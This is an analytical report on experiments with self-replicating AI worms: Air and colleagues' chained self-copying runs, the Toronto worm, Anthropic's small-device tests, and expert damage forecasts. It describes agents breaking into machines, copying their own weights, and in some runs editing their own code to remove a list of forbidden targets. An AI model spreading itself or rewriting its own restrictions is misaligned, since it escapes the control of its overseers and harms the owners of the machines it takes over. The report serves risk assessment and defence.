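| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
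| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Refusals are part of what happened in the experiment, but leaving them out gives a better measure of what a model can do. Leaving them out matters most for Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Refusals also varied erratically between targets, with Qwen3.5-122B refusing 62% of runs against the first, none of 114 against a second and 78% against a third. Air and colleagues attribute the last figure to the target's name, which appeared in the instructions. A safeguard that depends on such details gives little assurance about how a model would behave inside a real worm.

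Air and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single A100, matched GPT-5.4's 33% success rate. The comparison is uneven because Qwen3.6-27B had a smaller model to copy and could hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh context, while GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session and transfer about 119 GB of weights. Qwen3.6-27B's lead over Qwen3.5-122B is also uncertain, since the difference between 16 successes in 48 runs and 9 in 47 could be due to chance.

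The success rate without refusals rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is too large an improvement to be chance. Because the models are improving so quickly, the table shows the direction of progress better than it shows what current models can do.

### Where the runs failed

Nearly all of that improvement came after the break-in. The next table shows how many runs reached each milestone, leaving out refusals.

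| Milestone | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 47 | 48 | 36 | 37 | 36 | 36 |
| Found the application | 45 | 48 | 36 | 37 | 35 | 36 |
| Obtained login details | 34 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 35 | 36 |
| Logged in | 31 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 35 | 34 |
| Gained administrator access | 30 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 35 | 34 |
| Found the model's files | 12 | 27 | 35 | 37 | 35 | 34 |
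| Transferred the weights | 9 | 27 | 8 | 32 | 35 | 29 |
| Started an inference service | 9 | 16 | 4 | 26 | 34 | 12 |
| Copy answered | 9 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 29 | 12 |

Opus 4 gained administrator access every time, then usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 transferred them in most runs but seldom got the copy to answer. Opus 4.6 did both. The planted weaknesses were so easy to exploit that they did not distinguish between the Claude models, so the rise from 6% to 81% measures progress at installing software on a machine the agent already controls. It is weak evidence of whether the newer model could break into a well-protected machine.

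Breaking in was still an obstacle for the open-weight models. Qwen3.6-27B failed to obtain the login details in 20 of 48 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B failed to gain administrator access in 17 of 47. Qwen3.5-122B failed in another 15 runs because it never started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. Air and colleagues report that once a second agent had started, most failures came from running out of context or from transfers that timed out. They distinguish these failures from limits on the model's ability. The distinction helps predict how easily better engineering could fix the failures, but either kind would stop a worm that has nobody to restart it.

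### Chains of copies

One copy is not yet a worm. Air and colleagues therefore saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, started the new copy, and set it against a second target with a different weakness. They then did the same with a third hop. Without refusals, 9 of 47 runs succeeded at the first hop (19%), 10 of 114 at the second (9%) and 6 of 94 at the third (6%). Multiplying these rates gives the chance that a single attempt at each hop would produce an unbroken chain:

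**9/47 × 10/114 × 6/94 ≈ 0.1%**

That is about one chain in 930. If refusals count as failures, the rate is 9/124 × 10/114 × 6/421, or about 0.01%, which is one chain in 11,000.

Neither figure is a good forecast of how far a worm would get, because both allow each copy only one attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

**chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

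With ten attempts at each hop, the three success rates rise from 19%, 9% and 6% to about 88%, 60% and 48%. The chance of completing the chain rises from 0.1% to about 26%.

Real attempts are not independent. Each hop starts from whatever the previous agent installed, so a badly configured copy might fail ten times for the same reason, while a well-configured one might do better than average at every hop. The second and third sets of runs also started only from copies that already worked. Retries also help less if a defender notices the first few.

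A worm can spread even when most of its chains die out, because one copy can attack several machines. It spreads if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. At a 9% success rate, that takes 12 attempts per copy. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 12 attempts of that length would take 6 to 12 hours if the copy could find enough suitable targets.

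The falling success rates do not show that copies get worse with each generation. The share of runs that gained administrator access rose from 64% at the first hop to 94% and 96% at later hops, and the later runs mostly failed during installation. The targets also differed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an extra generation from that of a different machine.

In most of these runs, the researchers' software launched each new hop. Air and colleagues also tried having the agents launch the next hop themselves, which produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

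In one demonstration, Air and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B and rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the agent on the Canadian machine one instruction and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine, installed itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the agents exploited a different weakness each time. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working.

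This shows that a complete chain is possible outside a single server, but one successful run is not enough to estimate a success rate. If each hop succeeded 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did against the first target, a chain of three would succeed about 4% of the time. The researchers also supplied a vulnerable machine with a large GPU at every step and told each copy where to find the next machine.

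### The Toronto worm

In the Toronto-led study published in June 2026, Guan and colleagues made their worm find its own targets. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They released the worm from one attacking machine and gave it no advance information about the network's layout or flaws. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time.

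| Average result per run | Number | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Machines on which the worm gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines to which the worm copied itself | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure. But 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it is probably the share of identified flaws that the worm exploited. The error does not change the overall result.

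Guan and colleagues report that the worm identified the flaw in 82% of attempts and successfully exploited it in 44%. Two-thirds of the failed exploitations came from malformed code or commands, such as mismatched quotation marks, wrong settings or a later step that did not use the result of an earlier one. In another quarter, the worm had recognised the type of flaw but could not find its exact location.

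Guan and colleagues describe the 44% as covering all attempts, but it seems to leave out those in which the worm had misidentified the flaw. Their results for individual machines add up to 996 attempts, of which 337 (34%) gained administrator access. The lower figure better reflects how often an attack worked from start to finish.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself successfully 88% of the time. In earlier trials, the model kept making mistakes when it set up the software a new copy needed, so Guan and colleagues wrote tools that did the routine parts, and the model stepped in when those tools failed. The 88% therefore partly reflects the programmers' skill in refining the harness for this job, whereas Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses.

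The harness also supplied information that was missing from the model's training data. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after that data ended. Guan and colleagues gave the worm access to published information about the flaws, and it gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A small model can evidently exploit a flaw it did not encounter in training if someone has already described how.

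### How repeated attempts make up for failures

A worm that succeeds a third of the time can still capture most of a network because it can try again after failing. When one copy failed to capture a machine, another could try later, often with a different approach. Copies also shared the passwords they found.

Retrying helped the worm capture one Linux server in 9 of the 15 runs, although only 9 of its 44 attempts (20%) succeeded. It made about three attempts per run. Retrying helped much less on another server, where only 1 of 54 attempts (2%) succeeded. At that rate, three or four attempts per run were too few to make capture likely. The worm captured a third machine on its first attempt in all 15 runs.

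Retries compensate for random mistakes, such as a misplaced quotation mark. They do little when the model consistently lacks some ability, and nothing when a machine has no flaw the worm can use. They also create more activity for a defender to notice, but Guan and colleagues tested the worm with no defender, antivirus or other defensive software, on machines that could all reach one another.

Each target required hundreds of queries to the model, so the worm needed about five days to reach half of the network. Its growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas growth would normally accelerate if every copy kept making new ones. The worm may have spread more slowly because its copies shared limited inference capacity, or because they quickly ran out of easy targets.

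In one run, which Guan and colleagues left out of their averages, they accidentally packaged the test network's management passwords with the worm, which used them to spread very quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, and it spread through the network again. Few real intruders would find passwords for everything, but the run supports Air and colleagues' point that defenders have to disable every copy.

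In other runs, the worm edited its own code, including a list of addresses it was not supposed to attack. Barriers outside the virtual machines contained it. These edits suggest that people who release such a worm could not rely on restrictions written into its files.

### Whether the worm supplied its own computing power

Guan and colleagues call their worm self-sustaining because it is meant to run its model on captured machines. They say this reduces the attacker's cost per additional infection to zero and leaves no single point where someone could cut the worm off. Their main experiment did not directly test either claim.

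Five machines in the network stood in for computers with GPUs, because Guan and colleagues did not have enough hardware to give each one a real GPU in 15 simultaneous runs. The model ran only on the laboratory's shared pool of 30 GPUs. Requests from a captured machine went back through the copies that had infected it to the original attacking machine, which passed them to the pool. In the main runs, switching off that machine would have cut every copy off from the model.

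The attacker's cost in this arrangement would have been low. Thirty GPUs across 15 runs is two per run, and two GPUs use 336 GPU-hours in a week. At Air and colleagues' price of $1–2 an hour for an A100, each run would have cost $336 to $672, or roughly $16 to $33 for each machine that received a copy.

Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, using real GPUs. They gave the worm administrator access to the same five machines and measured whether it could install the model, start an inference service and launch a copy that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), compared with 30 of 32 (93.8%) for copying the worm without the model. Most of the difference came from trouble getting the model's software to run, and many of the runs by Air and colleagues had failed at the same point.

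Combining the two experiments gives an estimate of how often the worm would gain a new machine to run its model. In the main runs, 56 of 108 attempts (52%) on the five GPU machines gained administrator access. If 68.8% of those led to a working model, about 36% of all attempts would succeed. That rate is high enough to make the design plausible on a network with several vulnerable GPU machines. However, no run showed the worm capturing a GPU machine, installing the model there and using it to capture the next machine.

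Air and colleagues showed a model repeatedly installing itself on captured machines and continuing from each one, but only along a route the researchers had laid out. Guan and colleagues showed a worm that found its own way through a network but relied on inference from elsewhere. Together, the studies make a system that copies its own model and finds its own route more credible, but they don't show how well it would work.

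### The need for machines with GPUs

Air and colleagues think finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Their agents did not have to search for a target because they knew its address. They note that only a small share of servers exposed to the internet have suitable GPUs, but they expect that share to grow and capable models to need less hardware.

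Guan and colleagues are more confident that suitable hardware is common. They estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million datacentre GPUs over four years, and that most of these have the 80 GB of memory their model needs. They divided about $472 billion in revenue by the price of a GPU, but the prices they quote, $25,000 to $40,000, give about 12 to 19 million. The calculation also treats all the revenue as GPU sales.

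Even the lower figure is a large number of GPUs, but shipments do not measure how many a worm could reach. Many of these chips are in datacentres whose operators watch them closely, and a worm inside an ordinary company's network cannot use them unless it finds a way into the datacentre. In the Toronto network, 5 of the 33 machines (15%) counted as GPU machines, and all of them were vulnerable, but an office network might have no GPU machines.

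The Toronto design needs fewer GPUs than the one Air and colleagues tested, because most of its copies run inference on another machine. If the few machines with GPUs were lost, many copies would stop working at once, unless other machines could take over. Small models might eventually make GPUs unnecessary. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI worms may be only months from spreading between household devices.

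Copying the weights also requires a fast connection. At 100 megabits per second, transferring the 119 GB of Qwen3.5-122B would take more than two and a half hours, several times as long as a whole replication took in the experiments. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Air and colleagues had not suggested this, and saw it most often with Opus 4.6. With a download, the first machine doesn't have to send the file, but the new machine needs access to a public website, which the new machine's owner can block.

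### Experts' objections and the researchers' replies

Outside experts have mostly accepted that the prototypes worked but questioned how well they would work on real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results would look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because of the resources it needs.

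Air and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. They list the missing defences and describe the targets as easy, but argue that the new result is the copying, not the break-in. That is a fair reply to O'Reilly, since the agents installed working models after breaking in. But a worm has to do both, and monitoring could also interrupt the copying. Watkins's objection applies to the strongest models and has less force against Qwen3.6-27B, which needed one GPU. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian, in remarks that Futurism quotes, that the world is approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiments support the part about copying, but they did not involve a rogue AI or anyone trying to shut one down.

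The Toronto study drew similar criticism. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. He said even basic monitoring could detect some of its scanning and repeated attacks. Trevor Horwitz, the security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that the inconsistent configurations and old systems on real networks make it harder for a worm to spread. But Mike Wilkes, his counterpart at Aikido Security, pointed out that large companies tend to have the neglected systems and weak passwords that the worm exploited.

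In a New York Times article, republished by The Star as *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, objected that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off defences. The experiment supports his point about clumsiness, since about two-thirds of the worm's attempts failed. These failures only delayed the worm, because nothing on the network reacted to them. On a monitored network, the repeated attempts that made the worm effective in the laboratory could lead to its discovery.

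Others were more alarmed. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Fortune (2026) that the result was "bigger than Mythos" because a freely available model could keep searching for flaws without tiring. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology told Live Science that if someone patches one hole, the worm finds another. The runs did not test this, because nobody patched anything while the worm spread. The worm did exploit many different kinds of flaw across the network, so a single patch would not have stopped it everywhere. But a machine is safe from it once its owner has fixed every flaw the worm can exploit.

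Guan and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones, or survive active monitoring. They argue that the failures reflect the limits of one small model and will become rarer as models improve. They deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so they see the traces it left as a feature of the prototype that a real attacker might avoid. This counters the claim that such worms will always be easy to detect, but it does not show that a small model could stay hidden while making as many mistakes as this one did.

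The team's public statements differ on how hard the worm is to defend against. In the article that The Star republished, Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, told The New York Times, "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this". In the team's list of questions and answers, Guan and colleagues describe the test network as a worst case and write that "even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach". The second statement fits the experiment better. A worm that takes five days to reach half of an undefended network gives the network's owner time to respond, and the owner can stop it from spreading without making every machine perfectly secure.

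## Tests of small models on cheap hardware

The model in Guan and colleagues' worm needs a datacentre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and few homes or offices have a machine that could run it. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, took the worm as a sign that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here", but to spread among ordinary devices, software that carries its own model would need one small enough to run on them and capable enough to install the next copy. Anthropic published experiments on both conditions on 12 October 2026, in which some models were small enough and others were capable enough, but none was both.

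### What Anthropic tested

The study came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for risky behaviour. Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could find a cheap internet-connected device, such as a smart oven or Android TV box, get onto it, run there and continue to the next one.

Researchers bought 15 off-brand TV boxes for about $55 each, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. The model was a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take 13 GB, and each box has only 4 GB of memory, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The researchers therefore split the model so each box ran a small piece.

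Researchers split a mid-sized model across $825 worth of very weak hardware, and it ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. At that speed, the model produces about 1,400 tokens an hour, or roughly a thousand words of English. Because the researchers did the splitting, the test doesn't show that a model could arrange this for itself.

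A second experiment tested whether a model could set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. This matters because many of the server experiments failed at installing the inference software, and because household devices vary so much. The author of an ordinary worm has to prepare for every kind of device it will infect. Zhou and Freeman argue that a worm with a model could adapt to unfamiliar devices as it reached them, and this result is their best evidence.

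Small models also got better at the setup task when they left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations up to 84%, although the weights were the same in every generation. If each installation in a chain of three succeeded 45% of the time, about 9% of chains would be completed, compared with about 59% at the higher rate. The 59% is generous because 84% was the best result, not the average. Small models are evidently unreliable partly because they have to solve the same problem again each time, and they can overcome that part without becoming more capable.

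In the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested the whole cycle by starting a worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices on a closed-off network. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

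According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), GLM-5.2 is a large model with 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for any one token. All 744 billion have to be in memory because different tokens use different parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, they take 372 GB, which is the entire memory of 93 of the TV boxes.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | What it did | What was missing |
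|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model | 4.5 GB | Set up inference on 8 of 9 hardware types | Models of this size did not complete the whole cycle |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 13 GB | Ran across 15 TV boxes | Same, and very slow output |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | 372 GB | Reached all eight machines in 4 of 5 trials | Far too large for the devices it was spreading to |

GLM-5.2 did not fit on the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. The model it set up on each device must have been smaller. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, calls it crucial that no model in the experiments could both complete the process and fit on the hardware it was targeting.

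### Objections to the study

Zhou and Freeman left the imitation devices open to anyone, so the models did not have to break in. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. The researchers say their result is therefore an upper bound on how often replication would succeed in the real world.

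The bound may not be far off for the cheapest devices. Stanciuc gives the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator) that infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. That is right about breaking in, since criminals have been taking over household devices for years without a language model. A phone or laptop that gets regular security updates is a much harder target, and the study gives no information about those.

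Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to support its headline. Besides the open access, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and that the programs had explicit instructions to spread. The instructions would have been a serious flaw if the study had tested whether models replicate without being told to, but it tested their ability to do so.

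Kurtzer also denied that the experiment showed any self-replication, and he has a good case on this point. After a successful run, eight machines had a working model, but it was not GLM-5.2, the model that had done the work. Switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman are open about this, and they present self-replication on household devices as possibly months away. But their title says that AI models "may be capable" of it, which readers could easily take as a statement about the present.

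Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told the news agency AFP, in comments quoted by Arntz, that no one outside Anthropic had verified the work, but that the results were consistent with related research. That seems fair, since the Toronto group had separately measured how often its worm could install a model on a captured machine, and its results were similar, in that the step usually worked but often failed. However, the Toronto machines had datacentre GPUs. Anthropic's tests are the only evidence for household devices, and Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with the open-weight ones it is warning about. This is more a reason to repeat the tests than to doubt them.

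Chandrasekaran also thinks that people using AI to improve their attacks are a bigger threat now than AI systems going rogue. The record so far supports him, since people directed the campaigns that Anthropic and Google disrupted, and no known malware has carried its own model. But the two threats overlap, because the first small model to spread between household devices would most likely do so because somebody had built and released it.

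### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman's forecast uses GLM-5.2 as the threshold because it was the least capable model that completed the cycle. They measured how quickly small open-weight models have improved and extrapolated the trend. If the historical rate continues, small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. According to the Dispute Index, the researchers call this a rough estimate.

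The date refers to capability. Zhou and Freeman write that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible "soon after", so a headline announcing that self-spreading AI will arrive this year slightly overstates their claim.

The forecast assumes that the trend will continue and that a small model equal to GLM-5.2 in general would also equal it at replication, a long task in which one bad step can ruin the rest. Compression could make this less likely. A small model would probably have to run at 4 bits per parameter to fit on cheap devices, and Jang and colleagues found that some models make many more invalid tool calls at 4 bits even when their overall score hardly changes. The forecast also relies on a simplified test. Matching GLM-5.2 would show that a small model could spread between eight similar machines with open access, but the small model would also have to do this while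 running at the speed of the hardware it had captured, which GLM-5.2 never had to do.

However, models of a fixed size have been improving quickly. GLM-5.2 has the same number of parameters as its predecessor, GLM-5.1, but scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' general index, up from 40. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work by typing commands, it rose by 16 points to 78%. A model with a twenty-fifth as many parameters may not improve as much because it has less room to store facts, though software can supply some of the missing facts, as the harness in the Toronto study did.

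In the weeks after the study, commentators published responses arguing about how Anthropic designed the experiments and what they mean. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, while others thought it alarmist. None of the responses includes a new test of a small model, so they do little to confirm or undermine the forecast date. Unlike most forecasts about AI risk, this one is easy to check, because Anthropic could run the same eight-machine test on the best small model available at the end of December.

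### How far small models trail the frontier

An independent comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives some idea of whether the date is reasonable. As of August 2025, the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming GPU matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Small models improved quickly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 36% in June 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion, scored 74% in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, when it was one of the strongest models in the world. EXAONE, which fits on a gaming card, nearly matched that score about seven months later.

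More recently, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Combining the two gives a rough date. GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. If it was four months behind, it was about as good as the best closed models of February 2026. Models that fit on a gaming GPU should then reach the same level 6 to 12 months after that:

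**February 2026 + 6 to 12 months = August 2026 to February 2027**

Anthropic's forecast falls inside this range. This agreement mildly supports the method, but both estimates extrapolate from past trends, so both could easily be wrong for the same reason. The 6-to-12-month figure is also more than a year old. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag somewhat longer than the measured one. If the real lag were 15 months, the date would slip to May 2027.

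The larger problem is that "consumer hardware" can mean something much more powerful than a TV box. Epoch's example is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs up to $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory, eight times as much as one of the TV boxes. A model that fits on that card could spread among gaming computers and well-equipped workstations. To run on a single TV box, a model would need fewer than 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, and in practice a good deal fewer, because the box's operating system also needs memory. Neither forecast gives a date for a model that small to match GLM-5.2. Until one does, a replicator on such devices would have to split its model across several of them, as Anthropic did with the 15 boxes.

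### How long it takes to move the weights

A program that carries its own model has to get the weights onto each new machine. The time this takes follows from the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

**gigabytes × 8 ÷ gigabits per second = seconds**

Sending the 119 GB that agents copied in Air and colleagues' largest experiment would take 119 × 8 ÷ 0.1 = 9,520 seconds, or about 2.6 hours, at 100 megabits (0.1 gigabits) per second. The table also includes a connection of 20 megabits per second, because many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. The last row uses Nolan's figure for the largest frontier models, some of which may have more than 5 trillion parameters.

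| Weights | Size | 20 megabits/s | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gemma 4, phone format | About 1 GB | 7 minutes | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as copied by Air and colleagues | 119 GB | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits | 372 GB | 41 hours | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes |
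| 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 2,500 GB | 11.6 days | 56 hours | 5.6 hours |

These are minimum times that assume the connection carries nothing else, but they suggest that transfer is a serious obstacle only for large models on slow connections. A model of the size in Anthropic's forecast would cross an ordinary office network in minutes.

Besides causing a delay, the transfer gives defenders a way to detect the software, because a television box has no normal reason to send 13 GB to a stranger's television box. Stanciuc reports Anthropic's suggestion that internet providers could detect large files passing between devices that don't usually communicate, and quarantine the customers concerned. Downloading the weights from a public website would look less unusual, because people often stream films of several gigabytes.

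### What stays slow on weak devices

Anthropic estimates that a replicator on household devices would need a day or more to make each copy. Transfer takes little of that time. The devices are slow mainly because of how a language model produces text.

To generate each token, a computer has to read every weight the model uses for that token from memory. A datacentre GPU can read its memory hundreds of times faster than a cheap TV box can. When a model is split between machines, they also have to exchange intermediate results for every token over links far slower than the connections inside a chip, and one slow or busy device delays all the others.

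GLM-5.2 used an average of 43,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index, largely because it reasons at length before it answers. At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 TV boxes would need about 31 hours to produce that much text. MiniMax-M3, a weaker but more concise model, used 24,000 tokens per task, which would take 17 hours. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 only by reasoning for as long would therefore take more than a day on each such task, not counting the time the boxes need to read its input. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of queries for each machine it attacked.

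Household devices also go offline when people switch them off or home connections drop. If each of 15 devices is available 99% of the time and the model stops whenever one is missing, it runs 86% of the time. At 95% availability, it runs 46% of the time. Anthropic's 15 boxes belonged to the researchers, who had no reason to unplug them during a run.

Even a very large botnet has little computing power. Stanciuc reports an Anthropic estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf would have about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues quote. A criminal who wants to run a model therefore has little reason to hijack two million television boxes to do it, especially since conventional uses of a botnet pay better. Running a model on a botnet makes more sense for software that cannot rent hardware or that was designed to be hard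 to remove.

A worm that spreads slowly can still infect many devices. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one would become two million in about nine weeks, provided that nobody intervened and enough vulnerable devices remained. WannaCry, by contrast, infected 300,000 computers within days. Nine weeks gives defenders far more time to find the worm, study it and clean up, but many owners of a $55 television box will never learn that it is infected.

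### Models that come with the device

A program does not have to carry a model to a device that already has one. Technology companies are racing to build AI directly into phones, laptops, cars and household devices, according to AFP's report on the study, published by Digital Journal. If capable local models became standard in such products, a worm would need to copy only its agent harness, which can be a few megabytes and crosses a 100-megabit connection in under a second. It would no longer have to transfer many gigabytes, which is the most conspicuous sign of a spreading model.

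QUIETVAULT has already used AI tools that it found on its victims' computers, and SANDWORM_MODE contained a disabled feature for using victims' local models. Such tools could be expected only on software developers' computers. A model that came with every new phone would be on hundreds of millions of devices.

Built-in models are probably too weak at present to be much use to a worm. Phone manufacturers choose small models because the model has to share memory with everything else on the phone. In Anthropic's tests, models many times larger than the smallest Gemma 4 could not complete the replication cycle. A worm would also have to work with a different model on each brand of device. A rogue agent that spreads to preserve its own weights would have little use for someone else's model.

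Built-in models also give back some of the control that open weights take away. An app normally reaches such a model through the operating system, which puts the company behind the operating system in a position similar to that of a hosted model's provider. It could:

- require the owner's permission before an app can use the model
- limit how many requests each app makes, and refuse those from apps running unseen in the background
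- show security software which program is using the model and how heavily
- replace the model, or add filters, through a normal update

Limits strict enough to hamper a worm would also hamper a legitimate assistant that works for hours, and recording what people ask a local model would remove the privacy that often leads them to choose one. A company can preserve that privacy by recording how much an app uses the model without recording the text. If an attack needs hundreds of queries per machine, the amount of use alone could reveal it.

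Such controls work only while the operating system is secure. Malware with full control of a device could switch them off, or copy the model's file and run it separately. The controls would also help least on the devices where Anthropic expects the trouble to start, such as off-brand television boxes, whose makers may never issue an update. Arntz advises people to buy from reputable manufacturers that keep providing security fixes, which helps buyers but does nothing about the millions of neglected devices already in use. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to harden systems against replicators while also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay".

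## What experts estimate about AI worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters whether anyone would release an AI worm and how much damage it would do. Laboratory experiments can show whether a worm spreads, but they can't answer those questions. The study estimates that AI able to produce the most powerful kind of attack code could add billions of dollars a year to the damage from worms.

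In this study, a person writes the worm with AI help, and the finished program needs no model, much like FunkSec. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that change their own code after release, including the Toronto worm, whose attack logic Guan and colleagues describe as coming from a model at run time. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about malware that calls an LLM at run time, but the attackers' motives and the defenders' response matter for both kinds of worm.

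### Who answered and what they had to assume

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) took part in July and August 2025. In a second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered again.

Respondents had to assume that AI could help people write "elite exploits". An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to attack a computer. An elite one needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. WannaCry used such an exploit, developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked a month before the attack.

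In the survey's scenario, a study at the end of 2025 found that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to find a suitable flaw and write an elite exploit. The AI models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

In the first round, respondents estimated how likely it was that any worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and how much all data-damaging worms together would cost that year. They answered once assuming that AI made no further progress and once for the scenario. In the second round, respondents estimated how able and how willing different kinds of attacker would be.

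### The estimates

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts: no further AI progress | Experts: elite exploits widely available | Superforecasters: no further AI progress | Superforecasters: elite exploits widely available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

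The two baseline probabilities follow from the increases that Halstead and Righetti report, 3.5-fold for experts and threefold for superforecasters. NotPetya was the only worm between 2009 and 2025 that did roughly $10 billion of damage, a rate of about 6% a year. The superforecasters' baseline is close to that rate, and the experts' is about twice as high.

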